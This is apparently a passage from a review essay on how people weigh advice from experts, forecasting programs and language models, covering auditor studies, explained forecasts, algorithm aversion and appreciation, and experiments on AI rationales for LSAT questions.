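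Auditors who read these details rated the specialist as more competent, even though auditors don't regard such details as good signs of knowledge. They also rated him as more influential, by a wider margin.

The specialist's report came in three versions. In one he agreed with the client and gave good reasons, including an independent analysis. In another he agreed without doing that analysis, and said that the client's unusual adjustments "may be justified" without explaining why. In the third he gave good reasons for a higher rate.

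| Specialist's report | Ordinary specialist | High-status specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the client, good reasons | 5.38% | 5.44% |
| Agrees with the client, weak reasons | 5.39% | 5.65% |
| Disagrees with the client, good reasons | 5.76% | 5.99% |

*Mean discount rate that auditors considered most reasonable. The client used 4.7%.*

When the specialist disagreed with the client, auditors followed him more if he had high status (bottom row). Gold and colleagues had expected status to increase his influence just as much when he agreed with the client for weak reasons, because auditors would give him the benefit of the doubt. Instead, auditors chose a rate further from the one he had endorsed if he had high status (middle row). Status made no difference to the lowest rate they considered reasonable.

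So status did not make up for weak reasons. But auditors settled on almost the same rate whether the ordinary specialist justified his agreement well or poorly. They rated the well-justified reports as more persuasive (4.72 out of 10 against 3.39), so, like the specialists who discounted a close colleague's well-justified advice, they recognised the quality of the reasons but did not act on it.

A second experiment examined why status had failed to help. Gold and colleagues gave 41 auditors the specialist's conclusion, then his weak report. Auditors rated the high-status specialist as less credible than the ordinary one (5.1 against 5.9 out of 10) and rated the identical report lower for quality (4.1 against 5.2). The researchers believe that auditors expect better work from a high-status specialist and react badly when they don't get it. In a further experiment, with 42 auditors, a high-status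 specialist was less credible with a doctorate in electrical engineering, which is irrelevant to valuing property, than with a valuation certificate. The doctorate had this effect only when the specialist had high status.

The high-status specialist was also described as very self-confident, so part of this reaction may be the penalty Sah and colleagues observed for confident errors. The evidence that this loss of credibility changed the auditors' discount rates is weaker than the evidence from their ratings. People also don't always hold a failed expert to a higher standard. The students in Önkal and colleagues' study gave practically the same weight to the inaccurate analyst and the inaccurate taxi driver.

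### Influence without expertise

According to Gold and colleagues' analysis, high status helped the specialist who disagreed with the client because auditors saw him as influential, not because they thought him more competent. Challenging a client puts an auditor in an awkward conflict, which is easier with a well-regarded ally. The effect seemed to come mainly from junior auditors, who presumably need an ally most. The specialist's high status raised the rate they preferred from 5.65% to 6.05%, but hardly changed the rate managers and partners preferred.

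At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told each auditor one more fact about the specialist. Some learned that he had a professional certificate in valuation or financial analysis, and others that he played tennis with senior partners at the firm. Only the certificate raised their ratings of his competence. Yet auditors who heard about the tennis moved their preferred rate further from the client's than those who heard about the certificate.

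These auditors evidently knew that an advisor who plays tennis with the partners is no better at valuing shopping centres because of it, so an advisor's status can change a decision even when the judge doesn't take it as a sign of accuracy. Here it probably improved the audit, since the evidence suggested that the client's rate was too low. But auditors would presumably welcome a powerful ally just as much when the client was right.

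A judge may follow an advisor with an impressive title just to have someone to share the blame with, which makes experiments with labels harder to interpret. Students forecasting unnamed shares on a computer are unlikely to do this. But the finance professionals in Önkal and colleagues' Experiment 4 may have deferred to a well-known analyst out of habit, because they have to defend their decisions at work.

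### Expertise, confidence and intentions

*Determining the relative importance of antecedents to advice utilization during decision-making*, Bonaccio's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compares expertise with other factors that researchers had mostly studied separately. In two studies, judges responded to advisors who differed in expertise, confidence and intentions. The studies also varied whether other advisors were available. Each judge saw many combinations, so Bonaccio could estimate how much each factor affected that judge's reactions. Expertise and intentions mattered most in both studies.

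This seems to contradict Van Swol and Sniezek, who found that only the advisor's confidence predicted whether judges matched the advice. But their advisors were all experts, so judges had less reason to choose between them by expertise, whereas Bonaccio told judges directly how expert each advisor was. People may use confidence mainly when they lack better information, as Sah and colleagues' participants did.

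The ranking also depends on how much the advisors differed in each trait. Comparing a financial analyst with a taxi driver would make expertise look more important than comparing two analysts. Judges who read a list of traits may also respond to what they think ought to matter, whereas in conversation a confident tone might sway them without their noticing.

The importance of intentions fits Trouche and colleagues' idea that people discount advice because advisors may not share their interests. Bonaccio's result shows that people respond to an advisor's motives when they know them, but it does not establish that suspicion is why people discount an anonymous stranger's estimate.

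In the second study, Bonaccio left out some of the information about the advisors. Missing information hurt an advisor most, compared with positive information, when it concerned expertise or intentions. By contrast, the students in Önkal and colleagues' study gave forecasts from an unnamed source almost as much weight as the analyst's. They may not have thought about the source at all, while Bonaccio's judges were comparing many advisors and could see that something was missing.

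## A forecasting program that explained its forecasts

Companies use forecasting programs to predict sales and prices, but their staff often change the forecasts before using them. Like the advisors in Yaniv's experiments, these programs usually give a number without a reason.

*Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, 2008) describes two experiments by Lim and O'Connor. Graduate students received a good statistical forecast in each period and could keep it or change it. They earned more for accurate final forecasts, and the screen showed what they would have earned by leaving every forecast alone. They still kept changing forecasts and earned less as a result. In the second experiment, the researchers made the forecasts artificially accurate by averaging each one with the actual outcome. Students changed fewer of them, but their changes still reduced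 accuracy.

This looks like egocentric discounting with a computer as the advisor. If Yaniv was right that people discount advice because they cannot see its reasons, they should change fewer of the program's forecasts when it explains them. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) drew on the research on human advisors to choose two features of an explanation to test, its length and the confidence of its wording. (A DSS, or decision support system, is a program that advises a person who makes the final decision.)

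### Tracing steps and justifying conclusions

Computer scientists had been working on explanations since the 1970s, mainly for expert systems, which give advice by applying stored facts and rules. MYCIN, a medical expert system from that decade, could explain its conclusions to doctors.

By the 1990s, researchers classified explanations by their content. A trace explanation lists the steps by which the system reached its conclusion. A justification explanation gives the theory or causal account that supports the conclusion. If a program predicts that a share price will fall, a trace might show that it estimated the trend from past prices, gave recent weeks more weight and extended the trend by a week, while a justification might be that investors had overreacted to good news. Traces were the most common because a system produces them as a by-product of its calculations. Some systems also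 offered strategic explanations, which describe the overall plan for solving a problem.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared all three kinds by asking twenty practising auditors to evaluate the conclusions of a simulated expert system. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs the most. Auditors may find justifications especially useful because they can repeat a causal argument to a reviewer more easily than a list of a program's steps.

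Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. But they measured how far explanations changed beliefs, and in such fields the explanation may be a user's only way to find out that the system is wrong.

Lawrence, Davies, O'Connor and Goodwin applied the distinction to forecasting in a study presented at a 2001 conference. Their technical explanations described the forecasting method and why it was the right choice, much like a trace. Their managerial explanations described what the forecast meant in light of the past figures, which is closer to a justification. People who received either kind were more willing to accept the forecasts and more confident in them. Gönül and colleagues, including Lawrence, report the direction of these effects but not their size.

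It is less clear whether explanations also improved accuracy. Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence (2003), in *The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness*, state that short explanations improved it, citing a later conference presentation by Lawrence's team and an earlier experiment by Goodwin and Fildes. But Gönül (2007), in *User Perspective in Judgmental Adjustments*, says the explanations in that earlier experiment had minimal impact.

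### The same forecasts with four kinds of explanation

Gönül and colleagues gave 116 business students at Bilkent University in Ankara a booklet with 30 charts of weekly share prices. The researchers had generated the prices by adding random noise to a rising, falling or flat trend, but presented them as real. Each chart came with a point forecast (a single figure for the next week's price) and a 95% interval (a range meant to contain the price 95 times out of 100). Students could keep or change either.

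All the forecasts came from Holt's method, a standard formula that estimates a series' current level and trend and extends them. Every student saw the same forecasts with one of four kinds of explanation. The short explanations were about one line long, and the long ones were four or five. The confident explanations contained words such as "definitely" and "surely", and the unsure ones contained words such as "probably" and "possibly".

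In one example, a share's price had risen from 3,308 to 4,276 Turkish lira in three weeks. The forecast was 3,630 lira, with an interval from 2,530 to 4,730. In the short, confident explanation, a new government subsidy was "certainly responsible" for the rise, and "we strongly believe" the rise was excessive. In the short, unsure explanation, the subsidy "may have led to" the rise. The long versions added that the government had announced the subsidy in week 20 and that the rise was visible in the chart.

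The subsidy in the explanation was fictional. The rise was mostly random noise, and Holt's method uses only past prices, so it could not have taken such news into account. The forecast was still sensible, because a price in such a series tends to fall back after a random jump. An expert system can draw a justification from its stored knowledge, but a statistical formula contains no causal account of share prices, so the researchers had to write one. The experiment therefore tested how students respond to a plausible story about a forecast, not to an account of how the program made it.

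The students may not have thought of the advisor as a computer. The researchers did not tell them where the forecasts came from, and each page presented "our forecast" and "our explanation", so a student could easily have imagined a team of analysts.

Students also saw the forecast before making one of their own, so the researchers could not calculate a weight of advice. Instead, they recorded how often students changed the forecasts and by how much. A student who left a forecast alone may have found the explanation persuasive or may not have wanted the extra work.

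### Small effects of length and confidence

Gönül and colleagues predicted that long explanations would persuade students more than short ones because long explanations contain more information. They also predicted that confident wording would persuade more than unsure wording, as the confidence heuristic implies, though they recognised that certainty about share prices might sound unrealistic.

| Explanation | Point forecasts changed | Intervals changed | Average change in interval width |
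|---|---|---|---|
| Short, unsure | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, unsure | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Long, confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

*Changes to the forecasts in Gönül and colleagues' experiment. The last column counts unchanged intervals as 0%.*

The researchers acknowledge that the results supported neither prediction. Students changed point forecasts about equally often, and by similar amounts, whichever explanation they read. Confident wording went with more frequent changes to interval forecasts when the explanation was short, but slightly less frequent changes when it was long.

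In their abstract, however, Gönül and colleagues write that long, confident explanations were more effective at getting students to accept the intervals. This is true only of the size of the changes (last column), since students changed intervals least often after short, unsure explanations. The difference in size is also small, about 50 lira (13.7% versus 16.0%) for an interval 2,200 lira wide, as in the subsidy example.

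Even these differences may be due to chance. The researchers analysed 3,480 decisions as if each came from a different person, but 116 students made 30 decisions each, and a student who tends to change forecasts will change many of them. The reported p-value for the combined effect of length and confidence on how often students changed the intervals is 0.011. If each student's decisions had a correlation of only 0.1 with one another, the correct value would be about 0.2.

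The group sizes don't match either. The description of the experiment lists 30 students who received long, unsure explanations, 29 who received short, confident ones and 28 who received long, confident ones. The numbers of forecasts in the results imply 29, 28 and 30, respectively. Gönül repeats the discrepancy in the thesis. The description may contain an error, but if the groups are mislabeled in the results, the finding about long, confident explanations is about a different group.

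Confidence mattered little here, but in Sah and colleagues' study, participants who couldn't check their advisors followed the confident ones much more closely. Three differences may explain this. Sah's confident and unsure advisors differed much more than "surely" and "probably" do. The students in Ankara also had a better guide to uncertainty than the wording, because every forecast came with an interval, and the intervals were the same in all four groups. Finally, each student read only one style of explanation, so she could not use the wording to tell which of the 30 forecasts to trust.

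The explanations also differed little in length. The short ones were one line and the long ones four or five, whereas a language model can write pages. The short versions kept the main point and left out only minor details, so students who read the long ones did not learn much more.

### Explanations that students found helpful

In one class, 47 students also rated each explanation on a seven-point scale from "very misleading" to "very helpful". The researchers merged the ratings into three categories.

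| Student's rating | Point forecasts changed | Intervals changed | Average error of final point forecasts | Final intervals containing the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 54.8% | 63.0% | 26.6% | 71.8% |
| No real value | 41.3% | 50.8% | 19.8% | 80.4% |
| Helpful | 26.9% | 41.1% | 16.0% | 84.8% |

*Results by rating, from Gönül and colleagues.*

Students changed half as many point forecasts when they found the explanation helpful as when they found it misleading. Gönül and colleagues conclude that an explanation's persuasiveness depends on its information value, not its length or confidence.

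But this is a correlation, because the students chose the ratings themselves. A student who already expected the price to fall would probably find an explanation of the fall helpful and leave the forecast unchanged, even if the explanation had no influence on her. The researchers cannot rule this out, because they did not record what students expected before seeing the forecast. Some students may also be easily satisfied, so they rate most explanations as helpful and change few forecasts.

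Another possibility is that the program's forecasts were less accurate in the cases where students rated its explanations as misleading. Left unchanged, the point forecasts had an average error of 16.5%, according to Gönül. In those cases, the students' final forecasts were off by 26.6%, although their changes averaged only 8% of the forecast. Changes that small can hardly account for ten extra points of error, so the program's forecasts were probably worse to begin with. Many may have been for the most erratic charts, where any forecast looks doubtful and any explanation unconvincing.

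To show that helpful explanations persuade people, researchers would have to write explanations of the same forecast, some more informative than others, and assign them to participants at random.

### Some explanation or none

Every student in the 2006 experiment received explanations, so the results cannot show whether explanations work at all. In 2008, Önkal and colleagues added a group that received none. They used 18 of the artificial share-price series and asked an expert on share prices to review the program's forecasts, change them where she thought necessary and write down her reasons. All 128 students received her revised forecasts, and about half also read her reasons.

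Students who saw no reasons changed 77% of the point forecasts and 87% of the intervals. Those who saw reasons changed 55% and 67%. These differences are much larger and more reliable than those between long and short explanations or between confident and unsure ones. Even if every student had treated all 18 point forecasts alike, leaving only 128 independent decisions, a gap of 22 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.01).

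This experiment gives better evidence than Georgiev's small one that people are more willing to accept numerical advice when it comes with reasons. However, the reasons came from a human expert who had changed the program's forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show that people respond the same way to a program's own explanations. The students who received explanations also had to rate each one, which may have left them with less energy for changing forecasts.

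The expert's revised forecasts were slightly less accurate than the program's originals, though the difference was not significant. Her reasons therefore made students more willing to accept changes that had no clear benefit. The students' final point forecasts were about equally accurate with and without the reasons, but their final intervals contained the correct value somewhat more often with the reasons.

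In *Antecedents and effects of trust in forecasting advice*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2013) studied how much people trusted a forecasting program's intervals. People reported more trust when the program gave explanations. Those who lacked trust tended to narrow the intervals, which made them less well calibrated. Since people often narrow intervals too much, an explanation could help just by persuading them to leave the intervals unchanged.

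### Good forecasts that students should have kept

In the 2006 experiment, a student who accepted every forecast without reading any explanations would have done better than the average of each of the four groups. Gönül reports that students' changes made both the point forecasts and the intervals worse in every group. The average error rose from 16.5% to between 18.4% and 19.2%, and the share of intervals that contained the actual price fell from 87% to between 79% and 83%.

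The study could not test selective reliance, because students had no recognisably bad advice to reject. All the forecasts came from one method, which suited these series because each was a steady trend plus noise. Some forecasts missed badly, but only because of random noise that nobody could have predicted from the chart or the explanation. An explanation that led students to accept any forecast would therefore have looked as successful as one that helped them judge the forecast.

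For a proper test, the researchers could have replaced some forecasts with poor ones and written equally plausible explanations for them. For example, a poor forecast could have treated a random jump as the start of a trend.

Such a test matters because people can become more willing to accept poor forecasts. In an experiment by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes, people who had helped choose the forecasting method changed 16% of the forecasts, while people who had hardly been involved changed 37%. But the people who helped choose the method often chose a poor one. Fildes and colleagues conclude that people accepted poor forecasts they had helped produce more readily than better forecasts they had not helped produce.

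Fildes and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Goodwin asked the users, rather than the program, for reasons. When users had to request a change before making it, they made fewer harmful changes. When they also had to pick a reason from a list, they made even fewer, but still changed the forecasts that clearly needed it. The extra effort alone may have discouraged unnecessary changes, whether or not users thought harder about their reasons.

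## The same advice attributed to a person or a machine

The students who read Gönül and colleagues' explanations may not have realised that a program had produced the forecasts. Researchers test whether this matters by giving everyone the same advice but telling some people that it came from a person and others that it came from a machine.

In some of these experiments, people gave advice less weight when they thought it came from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In others, they gave it more weight, which is called algorithm appreciation. "Algorithm" here means any set procedure for calculating an answer, from a simple average to a machine-learning model.

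### An expert and a statistical method

Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods on forecast adjustments*, had people forecast share prices and then revise their forecasts after seeing advice. In Study 1, one group read that the advice came from a human expert and another that it came from a statistical method. The advice was identical and improved both groups' forecasts, but people discounted it much more when they thought it was statistical. Pálfi and colleagues put the weight of the statistical advice at 0.28, even though Önkal's team had told participants it was of good quality. For comparison, students in Önkal's later experiment with an analyst and a taxi driver gave the analyst's share-price forecasts a weight of 0.47.

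In Study 2, everyone received advice from two sources. When both were experts or both were statistical methods, the label did not affect the advice's influence. When one was an expert and the other a statistical method, the expert's advice had much more influence.

One likely reason is that two pieces of advice compete with each other. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports an experiment in which people kept 0.35 to 0.45 of the weight on their own forecast when they saw one recommendation, and about a third when they saw two. The second recommendation therefore took most of its weight from the first. If Önkal's participants did the same, they divided a roughly fixed amount of weight between two advisors. They had no reason to favour either advisor when both had the same label, but when one was labelled an expert and the other a statistical method, even a mild preference for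 people could have produced a large gap.

This doesn't explain Study 1, where people favoured the expert without comparing advisors. Perhaps two forecasts from the same kind of source partly corroborate each other, so people worry less about what kind of source it is.

### Another participant and an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. The advice they gave participants was usually an average of many people's estimates. Since averaging is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully attribute the same number to people or to an algorithm.

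In Experiment 1A, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some read that this was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. The two descriptions contain almost the same information, but people gave the advice a weight of 0.30 when told it came from participants and 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm.

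| Experiment | Question | Human source | Weight, human source | Weight, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A stranger's weight | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 1B | Next week's chart position of songs | 275 participants combined | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1C | How someone would rate a possible date | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2 | A stranger's weight | One participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
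| Follow-up | A visual estimate | One participant | 0.24 | 0.34 |

*Mean weight of advice in experiments by Logg and colleagues. Only in the follow-up did participants read how many estimates the algorithm had used.*

Specialists had predicted the opposite effect. A group of 119 researchers, mostly from a society for the study of judgment and decision-making, expected participants in Experiment 1C to favour human advice by 0.14, but participants favoured the algorithm by about 0.12.

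In the follow-up experiment, 671 people read that their advice came either from one randomly chosen participant or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 participants. They gave the algorithm more weight than the stranger, but fell further short of the best weight for it. The best weight for one equally good stranger is 0.5, and people fell 0.26 short. An average of 314 estimates has very little random error, so its best weight is close to 1, and people fell 0.66 short.

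Logg and colleagues also tested whether people would turn against the algorithm if they could compare it directly with a person. In Experiment 2, 39 of 52 people chose to see advice from an algorithm rather than from another participant. A direct comparison therefore doesn't always favor the person, and it seems to bring out whichever preference people already have.

### Which person the machine is compared with

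Önkal compared a statistical method with an expert, while Logg compared an algorithm with ordinary people. This difference probably accounts for much of the disagreement between their results. Bailey and colleagues' averages were 0.37 for advisors described neutrally and 0.48 for those described favorably. Logg's algorithms received between 0.34 and 0.50 in the five experiments in the table. They did better than other participants, but might not have outperformed experts.

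Other results fit this explanation. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. *Mortal Versus Machine*, Prahl's (2018) doctoral dissertation on human and automated advice, cites evidence that people trust a human expert more than an "expert" machine. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's views of their own competence affect their reliance on AI, cites a more direct finding that the way researchers present the person and the algorithm affects how competent each appears, which can produce either aversion to the algorithm or appreciation of it.

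But the human label can't be the whole explanation, because people also gave different weights to advice attributed to machines. In Önkal's study, advice from a statistical method got a weight of 0.28, less than the algorithm's in any experiment in the table. People may think that share prices are too unpredictable for a formula, or "statistical method" may sound less impressive than "algorithm". To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to attribute the same advice to an expert, a novice, a strong program and a weak one. Prahl expected people to prefer a novice machine to a novice person but knew of no experiment that had compared them.

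In some comparisons, the alternative to the machine's estimate is the judge's own. In Logg and colleagues' Experiment 3, 403 people had to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any information about the state, they chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose a statistical model's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

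People read that the model was "sophisticated" and built by thoughtful analysts, which gave it an advantage over the other participant, who had no such recommendation. But both groups read the same description, so the difference of 22 percentage points reflects people's attachment to their own judgment. When an experiment only offers a choice between one's own answer and a machine's, researchers can mistake ordinary egocentric discounting for distrust of machines. Similarly, the graduate students who kept changing good statistical forecasts in Lim and O'Connor's experiments might have changed a colleague's forecasts just as often.

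### Questions of taste and value

People's willingness to take a machine's advice may also depend on the kind of question. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions and hesitated to use them for tasks that seemed subjective. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation programs when choosing books, films and jokes.

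Yet people in Logg's Experiment 1C favoured the algorithm on a question about romantic attraction. They were predicting how a stranger called Mike or Julia would rate a possible date, not choosing a date for themselves. A friend who knows the judge's taste has an advantage over a program, but the human advisors here were 48 strangers who did not know Mike's or Julia's taste. People may therefore be warier of machines when they believe a human advisor knows something personal about them than on subjective questions in general.

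They may also doubt that a machine shares their values. Before his third study, Prahl tested two versions of a forecasting task on 50 Americans. Both used the same charts, but one group divided a budget between office products and the other divided food between refugee camps. The groups did not differ significantly in how hard they thought the decisions would be for a machine. But they differed in how closely they expected statistical software to agree with their own decisions, and not in how closely they expected another person to agree. This is weak evidence, with only 25 people in each group, but it suggests that people can think a machine is able to make a decision and still doubt that it would weigh lives and money as they do.

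### After a visible mistake

None of Logg's participants saw the algorithm make a mistake before deciding how much weight to give it. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen an algorithm's errors became less willing to use it, even though it was more accurate than they were. They were more forgiving of their own and other people's errors than of the algorithm's. People who had not seen any errors either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent, yet later writers often cite these experiments as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, as Logg and colleagues point out.

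Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, looked for the same effect in a forecasting task with advice from a person or a machine. They found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, participants reduced their use of the machine significantly more than their use of the person. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human advisor, though they had no relationship with that person.

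Prahl suggests that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and people to be fallible. If so, the same error is more surprising from a machine, which could explain why it lowers a judge's opinion more. Similarly, Sah and colleagues' participants marked down advisors who had claimed to be 95% sure and were wrong. A judge might also reasonably think that a person has had a momentary lapse, whereas a program will repeat its mistake whenever the same conditions arise.

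Either belief can be wrong about a particular machine, and the mistake does the most harm when the machine is better than the alternative. A forecasting program that is usually more accurate than its user will still sometimes make large errors. If the user stops relying on it after each one but keeps trusting her own judgment after similar errors, she will end up with worse forecasts.

In Prahl's second study, people made 10 forecasts with one advisor and then 10 with another, and each advisor was either human or automated. At first, they used an automated advisor more if it had replaced a person than if it had replaced another machine. But after it gave bad advice, they used it less if it had replaced a person, and they rated its advice lower in quality. Prahl attributes this to a contrast with the previous advisor, which makes people's expectations of machines more prominent. When software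 replaces a human advisor, staff may therefore welcome it at first but give up on it quickly if it gives bad advice.

Logg and colleagues describe experiments by Dijkstra in which people agreed with an argument about a logic problem more often when they thought it came from an expert system than from a person, even after seeing the system make mistakes. The mistakes may have mattered less because participants could read the argument and thought they could judge the answer themselves. But they were not judging the argument only on its merits, since its supposed source affected how often they agreed with it.

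The way researchers measure reliance may explain some of the other disagreements. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets distinguish two kinds of forecasting task. People either predict an outcome from several pieces of information, such as a state's income and number of airports, or extend a series of past values, such as share prices. Earlier researchers had found that people doing the first kind of task preferred algorithms until they received feedback about outcomes and then preferred human forecasts, but found the reverse for the second kind. Harvey and De Baets note that researchers had usually asked people to choose between forecasters in the first kind of task, but had measured how far they moved towards advice in the second.

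Önkal's 2009 results fit the pattern for series, since people forecasting share prices without feedback favoured the expert. Logg's Experiment 1B does not fit it. People there favoured the algorithm, although they saw a chart of each song's past positions, received no feedback and could move towards the advice. The main difference from Önkal's study is again the human source, which in Logg's experiment was a crowd of other participants instead of an expert.

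### Describing the machine

People usually give more weight to a human advisor's advice when the advisor is called an expert. Describing how accurate a machine is or how it works might have the same effect. According to Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, people are likely to learn an advisor's accuracy rate, because industries that adopt AI focus on accuracy.

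Pálfi and colleagues tested such a description with 157 British general practitioners. The doctors read 20 invented cases of patients with symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer, and estimated each patient's risk. They then saw an estimate from QCancer, a real risk calculator, and could revise their own. Half of the doctors had first read how researchers derived the calculator from the records of 2.5 million patients, what its estimates meant, and that it had distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time.

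The doctors gave the calculator a mean weight of 0.54, one of the highest in research on advice. But they ignored its estimate in 29% of cases and adopted it completely in 27%. The calculator was probably much more accurate than the doctors, so the researchers think the best weight was close to 1.

The description made no significant difference. Pálfi and colleagues conclude that it had no effect, and support this with a Bayes factor (a measure of how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another) that only just passed the usual threshold. At a given distance from the calculator's estimate, doctors who had read the description moved 0.37 percentage points further towards that estimate (95% confidence interval −1.17 to 1.90). Their first estimates were on average 16.5 points from the calculator's, so the upper limit corresponds to an increase in weight of roughly 0.12. In Bailey and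 colleagues' data, a good description of a human advisor increased the weight by 0.11, or 0.05 after correction for publication bias. The experiment therefore can't rule out that describing the calculator worked as well as calling a person an expert.

Most of these doctors already approved of cancer risk calculators, so the description may have told them little that would raise their opinion. They had also volunteered for a study they knew was about algorithms. People less familiar with a system, or more suspicious of it, might respond more to such a description.

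*Knowing About Knowing* cites evidence that algorithm appreciation declines as people receive more transparent information about the advice source's performance. Prahl's account of expectations offers an explanation. An accuracy of 90% is impressive for a doctor, but from a computer it may disappoint someone who expected it always to be right. For a human stranger, by contrast, nearly any evidence of skill is an improvement on what the judge had assumed.

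Details of a machine's workings may not persuade people much either. In Logg and colleagues' follow-up, participants knew that the algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates and gave its advice a weight of 0.34. In Experiment 2, participants who read only that the estimate came from "an algorithm" gave it 0.50. The tasks differed, and participants also gave the human advisor less weight in the follow-up, so the added information may not have caused the drop. But it clearly did not lead people to treat the advice as an average of 314 estimates.

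Professional experience can affect how much people use advice more than the label does. In Logg and colleagues' Experiment 4, 301 people recruited online and 70 US national security professionals received advice on the weight of the man in the photograph and on three forecasts, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the EU by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than from people, while the professionals heavily discounted both. This made the professionals' forecasts less accurate than the online participants' when the advice was attributed to an algorithm. The professionals discounted advice even on the man's weight, where they had no special expertise.

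Forecasters were similarly reluctant in an eight-month tournament on political and economic events. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) compared people who could see a program's forecasts with people who could not, and estimated that those who saw the forecasts gave them an average weight of only 0.14. The researchers had to estimate this weight with a statistical model because they did not record what each person thought before seeing the program's forecast. Everyone could also see charts of the historical data, so the program may have added little that people couldn't work out for themselves. Only the best forecasters trusted the program more when it was likely to do well, so greater trust among the others would not by itself have made their reliance more selective.

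The British doctors show that professionals don't always resist advice from machines. They used a validated calculator for its intended purpose, and they approved of such tools. They would also rarely find out that it had been wrong, because a single doctor sees few possible cancers. Pálfi and colleagues therefore doubt that visible errors would discourage many doctors from using it in practice.

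### Stated preferences and actual decisions

Many surveys ask people whether they would rather take advice from a person or a machine, but the answers are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found in two studies that people's preference for either source did not predict whether or how they used its advice.

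Love and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's stated trust in a machine differed from their reliance on it, though in others the two were closely related. In Prahl's dissertation, which includes a study titled "Utilized but Despised", people were generally less happy to receive automated advice and thought it was lower in quality. A person can dislike a program and still follow it because she thinks it will give her a better result, just as the auditors in Gold and colleagues' study could follow a well-connected specialist without thinking him more competent.

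People have sometimes rated language models more favourably than human advisors without being more influenced by their advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people discussed a donation with a language model or a human advisor, or received no advice. They rated the models as significantly more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but their final donations did not differ between the three groups.

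Neither human advisors nor language models changed average donations compared with no advice, so there was no measurable influence to compare, and the result does not quite show that people follow both equally. When advisors suggested an amount, the average suggestion was about £36 for both, but individual suggestions varied widely, so advice may have raised some donations and lowered others without changing the average donation.

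The labels were also less distinct than the researchers intended. Everyone who talked to a language model knew it, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed they had. The other 36% may have thought they were rating a machine. The researchers repeated their main analyses with only the participants who believed they had talked to a person. As chatbots become more common, experimenters may find it harder to convince participants that written advice comes from a person.

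Since the advisors wrote their own messages, the higher ratings could reflect how the language models wrote rather than what people thought of AI. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) varies writing style and source label separately. Its 285 US participants read financial advice with the same facts and recommendation, written in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community, and the source label was correct, false or missing. The study collected only ratings, including how far participants intended to rely on the advice, so it can't show whether they would act on it.

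*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* did measure decisions, and it included the human expert that Logg's experiments lacked as a comparison. When people saw a single recommendation, its estimated weight was 0.65 if it came from an enterprise AI system and 0.55 if it came from either a personal AI system or a human expert. The 95% confidence interval for the expert runs from 0.37 to 0.71, so the enterprise system's apparent lead could easily be due to chance. On the usual weight-of-advice measure, the expert was slightly ahead of the personal system, at 0.44 against 0.41. Neither measure shows anything like the strong preference for the expert that Önkal and Goodwin's team found in 2009.

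## Reasons written by language models

In most of the experiments that compared people with machines, the machine gave only an estimate or verdict. Language models usually add reasons. If Yaniv's account of discounting is right, those reasons should make people follow a model's advice more often. Whether they also help people notice when the model is wrong is a separate question.

Recent experiments mostly find that people follow right advice more often when a model explains it. Their results for wrong advice differ widely.

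### Questions from a law-school admission test

The most encouraging result comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 science and engineering students ten hard verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, each with four possible answers. The students saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten questions, and earned 10 shekels for each question they answered correctly.

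The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to each of four groups. One group saw only the model's answer. The other three also saw either a rationale written by the model, one written by human experts, or the probability the model assigned to each option.

| Shown with the model's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
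| Model's rationale | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Experts' rationale | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

*Results on the LSAT questions, from Cohen and colleagues.*

Students counted as recovering from a wrong answer only if they then chose the right one. Those who did not recover may have switched to another wrong option, so students followed wrong answers at most 72.5% of the time without a rationale and at most 52.5% of the time with the model's rationale.

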